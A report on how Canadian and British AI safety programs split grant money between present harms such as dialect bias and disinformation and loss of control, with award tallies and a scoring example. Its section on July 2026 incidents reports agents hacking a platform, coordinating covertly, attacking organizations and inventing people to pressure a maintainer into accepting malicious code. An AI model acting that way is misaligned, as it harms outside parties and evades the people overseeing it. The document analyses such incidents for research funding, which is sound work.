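# How an AI safety research program divides its money between present harms and loss of control

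## What the program has to compare

Funders of AI safety research pay for work on very different harms. Present harms, such as biased decisions, disinformation and AI-assisted cyberattacks, already occur and can be counted. Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways that people cannot easily stop or reverse. Funders with a separate budget for each harm rarely have to weigh one against another. But some programs pay for all of this work from one budget, so every award they make involves a comparison, whether or not anyone makes it openly.

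The comparison is easiest to see at the end of a funding round, when a reviewer has one grant left and two good proposals. One team wants to find out why speech tools fail speakers of certain dialects and fix the tools. The other wants better ways to maintain human oversight of autonomous AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Both teams are competent and both budgets fit, so the reviewer can't choose between the proposals on quality.

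Canada runs the clearest example of such a program. In November 2024 the federal government announced the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI). According to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), $27 million Canadian went to CIFAR, a research charity based in Toronto, for a research program within the institute. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) lists the program's concerns as "algorithmic bias, discrimination and the spread of disinformation", then cybersecurity attacks, then "the loss of human control and oversight in AI systems". The list also includes models that give unreliable answers, which is more a general defect than a separate harm. The program already funds work similar to both proposals the reviewer is considering. It pays for a network on dialect bias and for four projects that CIFAR (2026) describes as alignment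 research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

### Four hazards

A hazard is the harm a research project is about, while project risk is the chance that the project fails to produce the promised results. Project risk can be high when the hazard is familiar and very low when it is frightening, as when a team plans to interview the engineers who monitor AI agents.

Bias means that a system serves one group of people worse than another for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. For example, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) reports that language models often mislabel Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak, as toxic or offensive, and that social media platforms may then censor the people who write it. Speech recognition researchers have measured bias for years, usually by the word error rate,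 which is the number of words a system gets wrong, drops or adds for every hundred words spoken. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) describes a 2020 test of five commercial systems in which the rate for speakers of African American English was roughly double, even where the words were identical.

So far, bigger models have not fixed this on their own. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, and compared standard accents with the accent that the systems handled worst in each set. The average gap in word error rate ranged from 9 to 26 points, and it narrowed reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. Mojarad and Tang found a similar pattern in their own experiment on 10,036 utterances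 from 223 speakers. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently shrink the penalty for two ordinary features of the dialect, including leaving out "is" in "She happy".

Disinformation is false or fabricated content that someone makes or spreads to deceive. Brooks describes the worry in Canadian courts, where a party to a case can now forge video evidence quickly and cheaply. Maura Grossman, who co-directs the program's network on the subject, says "Somebody can go to jail or not go to jail" depending on whether a video is real. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to write, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments. They also find that people use AI for manipulation outside the laboratory,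 though not yet widely. Scams and faked intimate images are well documented, but systematic figures on how common or severe they are remain scarce.

The cybersecurity hazard covers attacks on computer systems that AI makes easier and attacks on AI systems themselves. For example, an attacker might insert malicious code into popular free software to reach everyone who installs it. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

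Loss of control has the least settled meaning of the four. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and in February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) gives nearly the same definition and makes the same judgment. But it cites the February report for that judgment, and the report's evidence predates December 2025, so the judgment does not reflect what happened in July.

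### The incidents of July 2026

That month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

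The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same weeks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge given to seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed odd traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

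A reviewer has good reasons to treat this evidence with caution. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, and it is firm that no model escaped its sandbox, the sealed test environment, because the institute had opened the internet connection itself. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI also cannot say how far the agent thought the scenario was fictional. But nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and in some runs agents overstepped even though they had working instructions. In several cases, they were stopped only because a person was paying attention.

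AISI's incident was not loss of control by the strict definition, because people regained control within the hour. But it met the first half of the definition, since AI systems acted outside human direction, and it affected strangers. A reviewer therefore cannot fairly mark the oversight proposal down for addressing a purely hypothetical hazard. Nobody yet knows how far these incidents are from an irreversible loss of control, so a proposal that treats the July events as proof of that larger danger would be overstating the evidence.

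### The four side by side

| | Bias | Disinformation | Cybersecurity | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it occurs now | Daily, in ordinary use; Metzger and colleagues found average gaps of 9 to 26 points for the worst-served accents | Often as fraud and faked images; Bengio and colleagues find manipulation real but not yet widespread | Regularly; criminals and state-linked groups already use AI | Never in full; agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs at AISI |
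| How well people can measure it | Error rates well, the cost to people poorly | Single cases well, totals poorly | Models' skill at finding flaws well, the damage due to AI poorly | Behavior in tests fairly well, the chance of a full loss hardly at all |
| How large it could become | Very wide, as more services rely on speech and language tools | Wide, if courts and the public stop trusting recordings | Severe, if attacks reach services that whole regions need | No agreed upper limit, and by definition hard to reverse |
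| Who bears it | Speakers of minority dialects and accents | Targets of fraud, people in court, the public | Organizations, their customers, volunteers who maintain software | So far a few outside organizations and volunteers; at worst, people who never used AI |
| How soon research could help | A fix within the life of a grant, but developers may not adopt it | Partly reliable detection tools within a few years | Quickly, though attackers can learn from the same findings | Months for better containment; unknown for much stronger systems |

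The first two rows are based mostly on evidence. The entries on potential size and timing are judgments, and sensible reviewers could fill them in differently.

Researchers can measure bias better than the other hazards, which gives a proposal on bias an advantage that has little to do with how bad the harm is. Even so, the numbers miss a good deal, because a person who gives up on a tool produces no more errors to count. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States. Of these, 53.5% reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion when they used voice tools, and 49.8% said that they stop using the technology when it fails them. All of them also described themselves as regular users, so many had presumably given up on a particular tool or task rather than on voice tools altogether. The study recruited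 them through flyers, advertisements and word of mouth, so the percentages do not generalize to all dialect speakers.

It is also hard to predict when either project would help people. Metzger and colleagues note that researchers have already developed targeted remedies for accent gaps, but nothing guarantees that the next generation of models will use them. Of the 61 developers' evaluations they examined, only 12 considered accents. A dialect project can therefore succeed completely and still help nobody for years. Parts of the oversight proposal might help sooner. After its incident, AISI began to build tighter network controls and live monitoring of its tests, and a laboratory could adopt research on either within months. It is unclear whether such controls would hold against far more capable agents.

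The reviewer also cannot take a ready-made comparison from the field's main reference work, the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2025 edition covered bias alongside other hazards. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias because other bodies cover it. That is a reasonable choice for a scientific survey, but it leaves a program that funds work on both bias and frontier risks without a common assessment of the two.

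### Where the categories overlap

The table also makes the hazards look more separate than they are. An agent that breaks into a company's network without being told to is both a cybersecurity case and a loss-of-control case, and AISI is analyzing its incident as both. The agent also invented identities, which is the kind of deception that disinformation researchers study.

European regulators also have to decide how to classify incidents. Stanciuc's Euronews article *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU's AI Act, which exempts research, covers models that escape a test environment. Stanciuc writes that the European Commission is nonetheless preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

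A project on live monitoring of agents would serve both network defenders and people worried about loss of control, so the program could file it under either cybersecurity or loss of control. If it chooses cybersecurity, its spending on loss of control looks smaller than it is. Applicants can also describe the same work in whichever terms they think are more likely to get it funded. In Canada the label might even affect where they apply, since the National Research Council runs a separate, government-directed stream of CAISI research with cybersecurity among its priorities.

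### The path of a proposal

Funders usually select proposals in five stages. The funder publishes a call for proposals that sets out topics, eligibility rules and criteria. Staff check which applications meet the rules, and outside experts score the ones that do. A panel then discusses the scores and ranks the proposals. The funder makes the final selection, normally close to the panel's ranking.

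*Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), CIFAR's call for small projects led by social scientists and humanities scholars, opened on October 3, 2025 and closed six weeks later, with decisions due in January. Proposals are evaluated by outside experts and the Canadian program's Research Council, a group of researchers and institutional representatives that CIFAR set up to advise the program. They score each proposal on five criteria, including originality, feasibility and potential impact on society, but none of the criteria concerns which hazard the proposal addresses.

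Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*, a notice to its own researchers about a 2026 call for larger networks, repeats the rule that proposals offering only technical solutions "will not be considered". That rule would exclude a purely engineering proposal on agent oversight at an early stage, before anyone compared it with work on dialects.

Throughout all five stages, the program is deciding both how much money each category of hazard gets and which projects to fund within each category. Reviewers know how to choose between projects in the same category, since two proposals on dialect bias, for example, share methods, literature and a rough idea of success. Dividing money between categories requires a judgment about what matters, and most review forms have no place to record that judgment.

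A panel that ranks all proposals on one list decides how to divide the money between hazards as it picks the winners, often without noticing. Suppose it has six grants to give, and ten good proposals on bias compete with ten on loss of control. All twenty would score within half a point of one another, but reviewers take a full point off every control proposal because it is harder to say when its benefits would arrive. Bias proposals then win all six grants, though no one on the panel voted to spend nothing on loss of control, and perhaps no one would have. With a separate call for each hazard, the funder sets the division before proposals arrive, and the panel only picks the winners. The reviewer with one grant left has no preset division to rely on, so either choice moves money from one hazard to the other.

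## How calls for proposals divide the money before review

Reviewers can compare only the proposals that arrive, and the funder has much influence over which ones do. In its call, the funder names the topics, decides who may lead a project and sets the size of a grant. A funder with several calls also decides how much money each one gets. These choices can determine most of the division of money between present harms and loss of control before anyone scores a proposal, even if the funder never discussed how to divide it.

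A topic list attracts people who already work on the listed subjects. Eligibility rules can exclude whole kinds of work. For example, if a social scientist has to lead, few proposals on new training methods will arrive. Grant size also affects the division, since one award of $700,000 uses as much money as seven of $100,000. A separate call can have the largest effect, because it can reserve a sum, called an envelope, for one category of work. Proposals in other categories cannot compete for that money, however good they are.

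### What Canada offered, and to whom

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal department that pays for the Canadian program, has a $27 million agreement with CIFAR that runs from November 2024 to March 2029. The public record of the agreement describes its purpose as research on "critical questions related to AI safety" and sets no amount for any hazard. The department's web page *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, which covers the institute as a whole, mentions synthetic content, including impersonation and fraud, and systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. It does not mention bias or cyberattacks, though CIFAR's program covers both. In practice, CIFAR and the people who run the program divided the money.

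In January, Hemmadi (2025) reported in The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that the program's first projects would include identifying AI-generated content, training models on machine-made data and protecting privacy in health care. The program's co-directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, explained their plans in a webinar the next month. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the program would initially focus on known current and emerging risks, not on the longer-term risk that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. It also would not fund work on AI's environmental impact.

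That did not amount to a decision against research on loss of control. The directors spoke only about the program's initial focus, and an agent that ignores its operator today is a current risk under any interpretation. Still, a researcher with a proposal on overseeing much more capable systems had a reason to seek funding elsewhere that month.

The first call was already open. It offered catalyst grants, which are small awards for new ideas. Each was worth about $100,000 for up to a year, and proposals were due on February 27. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists ten winners at $100,000 each. CIFAR presented two as work on misinformation, four on trustworthy language models and four on safety in real-world uses.

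A second call, for CIFAR's Solution Networks, ran from March 4 to April 15, 2025. These networks are teams of up to six core members who are supposed to build something people can use. Two won $700,000 each over two years. One is the dialect-bias network, which Brooks says will create the first bias and safety benchmarks for Nigerian Pidgin, along with a free toolkit for auditing language models. The other is building a free tool to help courts, and people representing themselves in court, spot AI-generated evidence. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian government body that funds research in poorer countries, funds part of the dialect network. Brooks does not say how much, so the program's own spending on bias is lower than the headline figure by an unknown amount.

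CIFAR funded alignment research separately, by joining the Alignment Project, an international fund that AISI leads. It directed Canadian applicants to AISI's website, with a deadline of September 10, 2025. Four Canadian projects each won $165,000 for one year, and CIFAR may extend them for a second. The total is $660,000 for the first year and would reach $1.32 million over two years if CIFAR extends all four.

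The call for catalyst projects that opened in October 2025 had much narrower eligibility rules. The lead researcher had to hold a faculty post at a Canadian university and have expertise in the social sciences or humanities, though CIFAR encouraged applicants to bring in computer scientists and offered to introduce them. The call listed twenty research questions under four headings. Six concerned generative AI and synthetic content. One was how social scientists could help with "misalignments between AI objectives and human values", and security appeared only as an example in brackets. Applicants could also propose other topics.

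CIFAR expected to fund up to six of these projects but funded eight. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, gives only their total, which is over $1 million. The call capped each award at $70,000 a year for two years, so the eight awards total at most $1.12 million and average between $125,000 and $140,000.

The latest call, which closed on April 21, 2026, offered places for up to three more networks. It had two streams, one on the risks of synthetic content and one on AI safety in the Global South. The two networks that won in 2025 have similar subjects, forged evidence and a West African language. According to Memorial University's notice, the rules exclude proposals that are purely technical or that mainly aim to produce new knowledge. A theoretical project on controlling advanced agents would be excluded on both grounds. In June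 2026, CIFAR's list of networks still showed only the two safety networks from 2025, so the figures below end with the awards of March 2026.

Those awards total at least $4.06 million across 24 projects. The first twelve account for $2.4 million, the total Davidson gives for 2025. Her review of that year also praises a studio working on companion chatbots at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, and a study by Toronto's Vector Institute of 11 AI models. The count excludes both because they are not among the twelve announced grants and she gives no amounts for them. The 24 projects have used about 15% of the $27 million, so a few large awards could still change how the money is divided.

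### What the 24 projects are about

CIFAR publishes a description of about a paragraph for each project but does not sort the projects by hazard. The table below sorts them by applying a fixed rule to those descriptions alone.

The strict count includes a project under a hazard only if its description presents that harm as the main problem. For loss of control, that means AI systems departing from what people direct them to do, or people struggling to oversee and control them. The broad count adds projects that mention the harm as a consequence, projects whose results would clearly help people who work on it, and anything that CIFAR presents as alignment research. It can include a project under two hazards. "Other" means a present harm outside the program's main categories, such as a loss of privacy. The March 2026 awards appear at $125,000 each, the lowest average that fits the announced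 total.

| Project and lead researchers | Award | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting foreign influence campaigns (Taylor, McQuinn) | $100,000 | Disinformation | Disinformation |
| Protecting databases of linked facts from false entries (Bagheri, Tang, Fung) | $100,000 | Disinformation | Disinformation |
| Explaining what drives language models' answers (Bengio) | $100,000 | None | Loss of control |
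| Sexual images and leaked private data from image generators (Park) | $100,000 | Other | Other |
| Alignment through debate between AI agents (Hadfield) | $100,000 | None | Loss of control |
| Automated attacks that expose models' weaknesses (Gidel) | $100,000 | None | Cybersecurity |
| Safe autonomous chemistry laboratories (Aspuru-Guzik) | $100,000 | None | Loss of control |
| Safety testing for robots, coding tools and cars (Khomh, Ma, Goebel) | $100,000 | None | None |
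| Engineers' control over AI coding tools (Cheung, Guo) | $100,000 | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Rules for semi-autonomous agents (McIlraith) | $100,000 | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Dialect-bias network (Seyyed-Kalantari, Ogbuokiri) | $700,000 | Bias | Bias |
| Courts network (Bagheri, Grossman) | $700,000 | Disinformation | Disinformation |
| Guarantees for groups of AI agents (Jin) | $165,000 | Loss of control | Loss of control |
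| Whether retraining can correct misaligned models (Kong) | $165,000 | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Physics data for studying how AI learns (Kahn) | $165,000 | None | Loss of control |
| Estimating very rare failures (Jiang) | $165,000 | None | Loss of control; cybersecurity |
| AI that corrects factual misconceptions (Godbout and others) | $125,000 | Disinformation | Disinformation |
| Indigenous governance of AI (Lemieux and others) | $125,000 | None | Bias |
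| Alignment with diverse public values (Possnig, Creager, Lamba) | $125,000 | None | Loss of control |
| Repeated chatbot use and political attitudes (Sevi, Mekik) | $125,000 | None | Disinformation |
| Giving models a grasp of social context (Ratto, Jin) | $125,000 | None | Bias |
| Certifying AI for professional roles (Perla, Leyton-Brown, Wang) | $125,000 | None | Loss of control |
| Artificial empathy in health care (Inzlicht) | $125,000 | None | Other; loss of control |
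| Safeguards against political persuasion by AI (Wynes, Johnson) | $125,000 | None | Disinformation |

The totals depend heavily on which count one uses.

| | Strict: projects | Strict: dollars | Broad: projects | Broad: dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1 | $700,000 | 3 | $950,000 |
| Disinformation | 4 | $1,025,000 | 6 | $1,275,000 |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | $0 | 2 | $265,000 |
| Other present harms | 1 | $100,000 | 2 | $225,000 |
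| **All present harms** | **6** | **$1,825,000 (45%)** | **13** | **$2,715,000 (67%)** |
| **Loss of control** | **4** | **$530,000 (13%)** | **12** | **$1,535,000 (38%)** |
| Neither | 14 | $1,705,000 (42%) | 1 | $100,000 (2%) |

Two projects count on both sides in the broad columns, which is why the percentages there add up to more than 100.

The program looks fairly balanced by number of projects, with six against four on the strict count and thirteen against twelve on the broad one. Present harms received much more money on both counts. The two networks account for most of the difference, since they received $1.4 million of the $1.825 million that went strictly to present harms. Without them, loss of control would have received more, with $530,000 against $425,000.

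Timing also explains part of that lead. CIFAR committed two years of money to the networks and one year to the alignment projects. The networks cost $700,000 a year and the alignment projects $660,000. If all four alignment projects get their second year of money, the strict share for loss of control rises from 13% to 18%.

More than half the projects change category between the two counts, so a critic could choose the count that better supports their criticism. Some projects are hard to classify. Yonatan Kahn's project uses simulated physics data to study how AI systems learn and generalize. He mentions no harm in his description, and the project is in the loss-of-control column only because CIFAR funded it as alignment research. Yoshua Bengio's work on explanations is mostly about whether people can trust a model's output, but he hopes it will lead to a guardrail that monitors AI agents.

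The title of Michael Inzlicht's project includes "deceptive alignment", a term that alignment researchers use for a model that behaves well during training and secretly pursues something else. Inzlicht uses it to mean a chatbot whose warm manner leads patients and doctors to trust it too much. That is much closer to a present harm, so a search for alignment terms in the project titles would wrongly count the project as work on loss of control.

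The strict column also has a doubtful case. Jackie Cheung and Jin Guo want software engineers to better understand and control their AI coding tools. That is human oversight in the ordinary sense, but an engineer can usually undo what a coding tool has done, so the harm may not be hard to reverse. Leaving their project out would lower the strict total for loss of control to $430,000.

### Where cybersecurity went

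CIFAR lists preventing cyberattacks among its concerns, but none of the 24 projects focuses mainly on it. The closest is Gauthier Gidel's search for weaknesses in language models, which concerns attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use them.

One explanation is that the government assigned the subject to the National Research Council, the federal research agency that runs the institute's other stream. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), CIFAR funds projects that researchers propose, while the Council takes on "direct government priorities like cybersecurity".

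There is little later evidence for this. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, reports 13 projects in the Council's stream. Its examples are deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. It doesn't mention cybersecurity, though the examples may not cover every project. The note gives no amounts, but the Council's stream evidently pays for some work on both disinformation and autonomous agents, so CIFAR's awards show only part of what Canada spends on either.

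Some cybersecurity work may also happen outside the institute. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the 2026 plan from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the government promises to work with law enforcement and intelligence agencies to speed up applied research on cyber defense. It also commits another $50 million to the AI Safety Institute for tracking emerging risks, technical research and model evaluations. This equals the institute's entire original budget, but the plan does not split it between CIFAR and the Council.

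Whether the Council has taken up cybersecurity makes little difference to the reviewers at CIFAR. Applicants who read the launch announcement could reasonably conclude that the subject was someone else's responsibility. If the Council then did little on it, the hazard would get little money from either stream, even though no one had judged it unimportant.

### Britain's two programs

The UK has run two separate competitions, and it publishes enough about them to work out success rates, which CIFAR's announcements do not allow.

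The Systemic AI Safety Grants funded research on protecting the services and institutions that now use AI. According to *Strengthening AI resilience*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. A panel of experts assessed those on merit and potential impact, and AISI then chose 20 for grants of up to £200,000 each. At most 7% of applications succeeded, and the grants totaled no more than £4 million.

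The Alignment Project was much larger. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, then invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. It helped them improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the proposals. Sixty projects won funding, at most 7.5% of applications. The fund totals £27 million, and grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

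The two competitions funded almost the same share of applicants overall, but the Alignment Project rejected more of them at the first stage. The systemic program shortlisted about a quarter of its applicants and funded a quarter of those. The Alignment Project advanced only one in eight past the first stage, then funded more than half of those. Relevance was one of the criteria at that first stage, so most of the sorting by subject probably happened on short applications, before expert review.

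No panel weighed the two programs against each other. The alignment fund is nearly seven times the maximum cost of the systemic grants because of decisions about how much money to raise for each. That ratio is only a rough guide to the split between present harms and loss of control, because the systemic program was never limited to present harms. Two of its winning projects deal with disinformation and at least two with privacy, but six of the twenty titles mention AI agents, including one on the safety of agents that operate computers.

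None of the twenty titles mentions bias or discrimination, and neither do the seven focus areas that AISI lists. In February 2025 the British government renamed the institute, until then the AI Safety Institute, and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That change may not explain the omission, because the government had already announced the grants program at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Some winners may also study unfair treatment under other headings, such as AI in health care or in the courts. The renaming is better evidence about who would apply next time, because a researcher on dialect bias who read the announcement would be unlikely to spend weeks on a proposal to that institute.

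When AISI announced the sixty alignment grants, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. It now says on the Alignment Project website that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants. Canadian alignment researchers applied through this fund, so CIFAR would have to find another partner or run its own call to offer them another round.

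### Did the calls or the reviewers decide?

The record partly supports the conclusion that Canada's split came from its separate calls and that reviewers rarely had to compare a present harm with loss of control.

The alignment call limited its $660,000 to alignment research before review began, so projects on dialects or deepfakes never competed for it. The call provided $330,000 of the $530,000 that went strictly to loss of control. If the call had not existed and CIFAR had kept the money, the strict share for loss of control would have been 6% instead of 13%.

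This explanation fits the present harms less well. Their largest awards came from the 2025 networks call, and nothing suggests that CIFAR had reserved it for bias or disinformation. Before the call opened, Lowey described the networks as a way to work on longer-term problems, such as how to share information about AI systems' vulnerabilities. A network on overseeing agents could presumably have applied. Several may have applied and lost, which would mean that reviewers did compare hazards, or none may have applied, because control researchers seldom have a tool ready for courts or communities to use. Only a list of applications by topic could show which happened, and CIFAR's announcements don't include one.

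The first catalyst call comes closest to an open contest. All the grants were the same size, the leaders could come from any discipline, and the directors had just spoken in favor of addressing current and emerging risks. The ten winning projects were almost evenly divided. On the strict count, three concerned present harms and two concerned loss of control. On the broad count, four concerned present harms and five concerned loss of control. Ten projects are too few to prove that reviewers were impartial, but they show that work on loss of control could win an open competition in Canada without money reserved for it.

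The second catalyst call, with its rule about social scientists, had the opposite outcome. None of its eight winning projects counts strictly as work on loss of control. Three study how AI changes what people believe about politics or public facts, a subject on which social scientists have the methods and the track record. The eligibility rule seems to have caused this, though a change in who applied or in what reviewers preferred would have produced the same result.

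Grant size seems to have mattered more than either the topics or the reviewers. If the same projects had won but each network had received $100,000, like the first catalyst projects, present harms would have received $625,000 on the strict count and loss of control $530,000. Nearly all of the dollar gap comes from making network grants seven times as large as catalyst grants, which CIFAR decided before it knew which networks would apply.

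If CIFAR funds three new networks at the same rate, they will add $2.1 million, with one stream reserved for synthetic content. Unless a team in the Global South stream chooses to work on the control of AI systems, the strict share for loss of control would fall below 9%, again without any reviewer having voted for it.

### The argument over envelopes

Since calls for proposals already shape how the money is divided, a funder might prefer to choose the division openly and set a separate budget for each hazard. The main argument for doing so is that reviewers make a particular kind of error when they compare unlike proposals.

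A proposal's score can be thought of as the sum of three parts:

score = quality + hazard adjustment + random error

Quality is how good the proposal is as research on its own subject. The hazard adjustment is whatever a panel adds or subtracts because of the harm the proposal addresses. Random error is everything else, such as the effect of a reviewer being tired or misreading the budget. Random errors differ between reviewers and partly cancel out, so averaging five independent reviewers' scores cuts the typical error by a little more than half. If the reviewers share a view of the hazard, averaging doesn't change the adjustment. The adjustment shifts every proposal in the category by the same amount, like the full point that reviewers took off every control proposal in the earlier example.

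Within an envelope, every proposal carries roughly the same adjustment, so the adjustment no longer affects the ranking and the panel only has to judge quality. This protection matters most when opinions about a hazard are strong and the evidence is weak, as with loss of control.

Someone still has to decide how big each envelope should be, and that person has no better evidence than the panel. Using an envelope means that fewer people judge the hazards, and they do so earlier. But outsiders can see the amount and argue that, for example, $660,000 is too little or too much for alignment, which they couldn't do if reviewers made the adjustment in their heads and never wrote it down.

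The standard complaint against envelopes is that they fund weak projects in one category while strong ones in another are rejected. Suppose a panel has six grants, three reserved for bias and three for loss of control, and receives ten good proposals on bias but only two good ones on loss of control. The third loss-of-control grant goes to a weak proposal, and seven good bias proposals get nothing. The risk is greatest in a young field with few teams, and when a funder enlarges an envelope faster than the field can grow.

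The British figures give no clear sign of this. Overall success rates were nearly equal in the two programs. Sixty of the 101 shortlisted alignment proposals won, against 20 of 82 in the systemic program, but the alignment shortlist was far more selective. Even equal success rates are weak evidence of equal quality, because one field may attract more hopeless applications. To compare quality directly, a funder would have to send a sample of proposals from both programs to the same reviewers, who would then have to make the comparison between fields that separate envelopes were meant to avoid.

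Separate envelopes also give an advantage to researchers who can describe their work in more than one way. Zhijing Jin won an alignment grant for work on groups of AI agents and shares a sociotechnical grant for work on social context in language models. Ebrahim Bagheri has a catalyst grant on false information in databases and co-directs the courts network. Bengio has a catalyst grant from CIFAR, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, won money from the Alignment Project for an AI system designed to make its reasoning easier to inspect. These grants don't suggest that any of them exaggerated how well their work fit a call, and strong researchers often work on several problems. But if a less established team has only one project and it falls between two calls, it may not fit either.

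Reserving money for one category can attract funding that a common budget would not. The Alignment Project started with just over £15 million and grew to £27 million as partners joined, with £5.6 million coming from OpenAI. A company that builds advanced AI has obvious reasons to pay for alignment research, but it probably would not have put the same money into a fund that also paid for work on dialect bias. This makes it harder for the funder to tell how much a reserved sum takes from other categories, since some of the money was never available to them.

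A funder can combine a common list with a fixed quota by reserving two of the six grants for each hazard and awarding the last two to the best remaining proposals of either kind. In the example with only two good control proposals, both would win reserved grants, and the other four grants would go to good proposals on bias. If both fields were strong but the panel was prejudiced against control, control would still get its two reserved grants, because the panel's view of the hazards would affect only the last two awards.

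The funder could also set a minimum standard and carry unspent money over to the next round, so that it never has to fund a weak proposal just to spend the money set aside. CIFAR has already departed from its planned numbers, funding eight sociotechnical projects after planning for at most six. Carrying money over would be harder for a program whose agreement ends on a fixed date, as CIFAR's does in March 2029.

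## How scores on unlike criteria become one ranking

Funders have to rank proposals whether they keep one list or several separate budgets, and most do it with scores. Reviewers rate each proposal on several criteria, and the funder combines the ratings into one total. Turning judgments on unlike criteria into a single score or ranking is called commensuration. In a close contest, it can determine which hazard gets the money.

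### One score decides the example

CIFAR's October 2025 call for sociotechnical projects gave each criterion a weight, meaning its share of the total score. The call includes no scoring scale, so the example below assumes that reviewers score each criterion from 1 to 5 and that CIFAR adds the weighted scores. It uses the two proposals that the reviewer with one grant left had to choose between, and assumes that a social scientist leads each, as the call required.

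| Criterion | Weight | Bias project | Oversight project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality and significance | 25% | 3 | 5 |
| Potential societal impact | 35% | 4 | x |
| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% | 4 | 4 |
| Feasibility | 15% | 5 | 3 |
| Multidisciplinarity of the team | 10% | 4 | 3 |

The total is a weighted sum:

total = 0.25 × originality + 0.35 × impact + 0.15 × applicants + 0.15 × feasibility + 0.10 × multidisciplinarity

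Bias project: 0.75 + 1.40 + 0.60 + 0.75 + 0.40 = 3.90

Oversight project: 1.25 + 0.35x + 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 2.60 + 0.35x

The oversight project wins only if its impact score, x, is greater than 1.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 3.71. With a score of 4 it wins 4.00 to 3.90, and with a 3 it loses 3.65 to 3.90.

Adding reviewers doesn't make the result much more stable. Suppose five reviewers agree on everything except the oversight project's impact, which four of them score 4 and one scores 3. The project wins with 3.93, but if a second reviewer also gives it a 3, its total falls to 3.86 and it loses.

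Reviewers can check most of the other scores against details in the application, such as a CV or a timeline. But the impact score depends on how likely a serious loss of control is, how bad it would be and how much one small project could reduce the danger. Sensible reviewers disagree about all three, and here that determines which project gets the grant.

### What a five-point scale hides

The lowest and highest impact scores are four points apart, which is worth 1.4 points in the total. However large a harm is, its size can't raise a proposal's total by more than that. This limit matters little when all the proposals concern harms of similar size, but it matters a great deal if the harms might differ a thousandfold, because reviewers then have to fit the whole range into five scores and could do so in several ways.

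| Harm a project would prevent (in arbitrary units) | Score if each point stands for an equal amount | Score if each point stands for an equal multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 2.33 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 3.67 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

When a scale from 1 to 5 covers a thousandfold range of harm, its points can be spaced by equal amounts or by equal multiples. With equal amounts, nearly every ordinary harm scores close to 1. With equal multiples, each point represents about 5.6 times as much harm as the one below. A reviewer could also ignore both methods and give a 5 to anything that sounds like a major social problem, and the scores would then no longer show the thousandfold difference.

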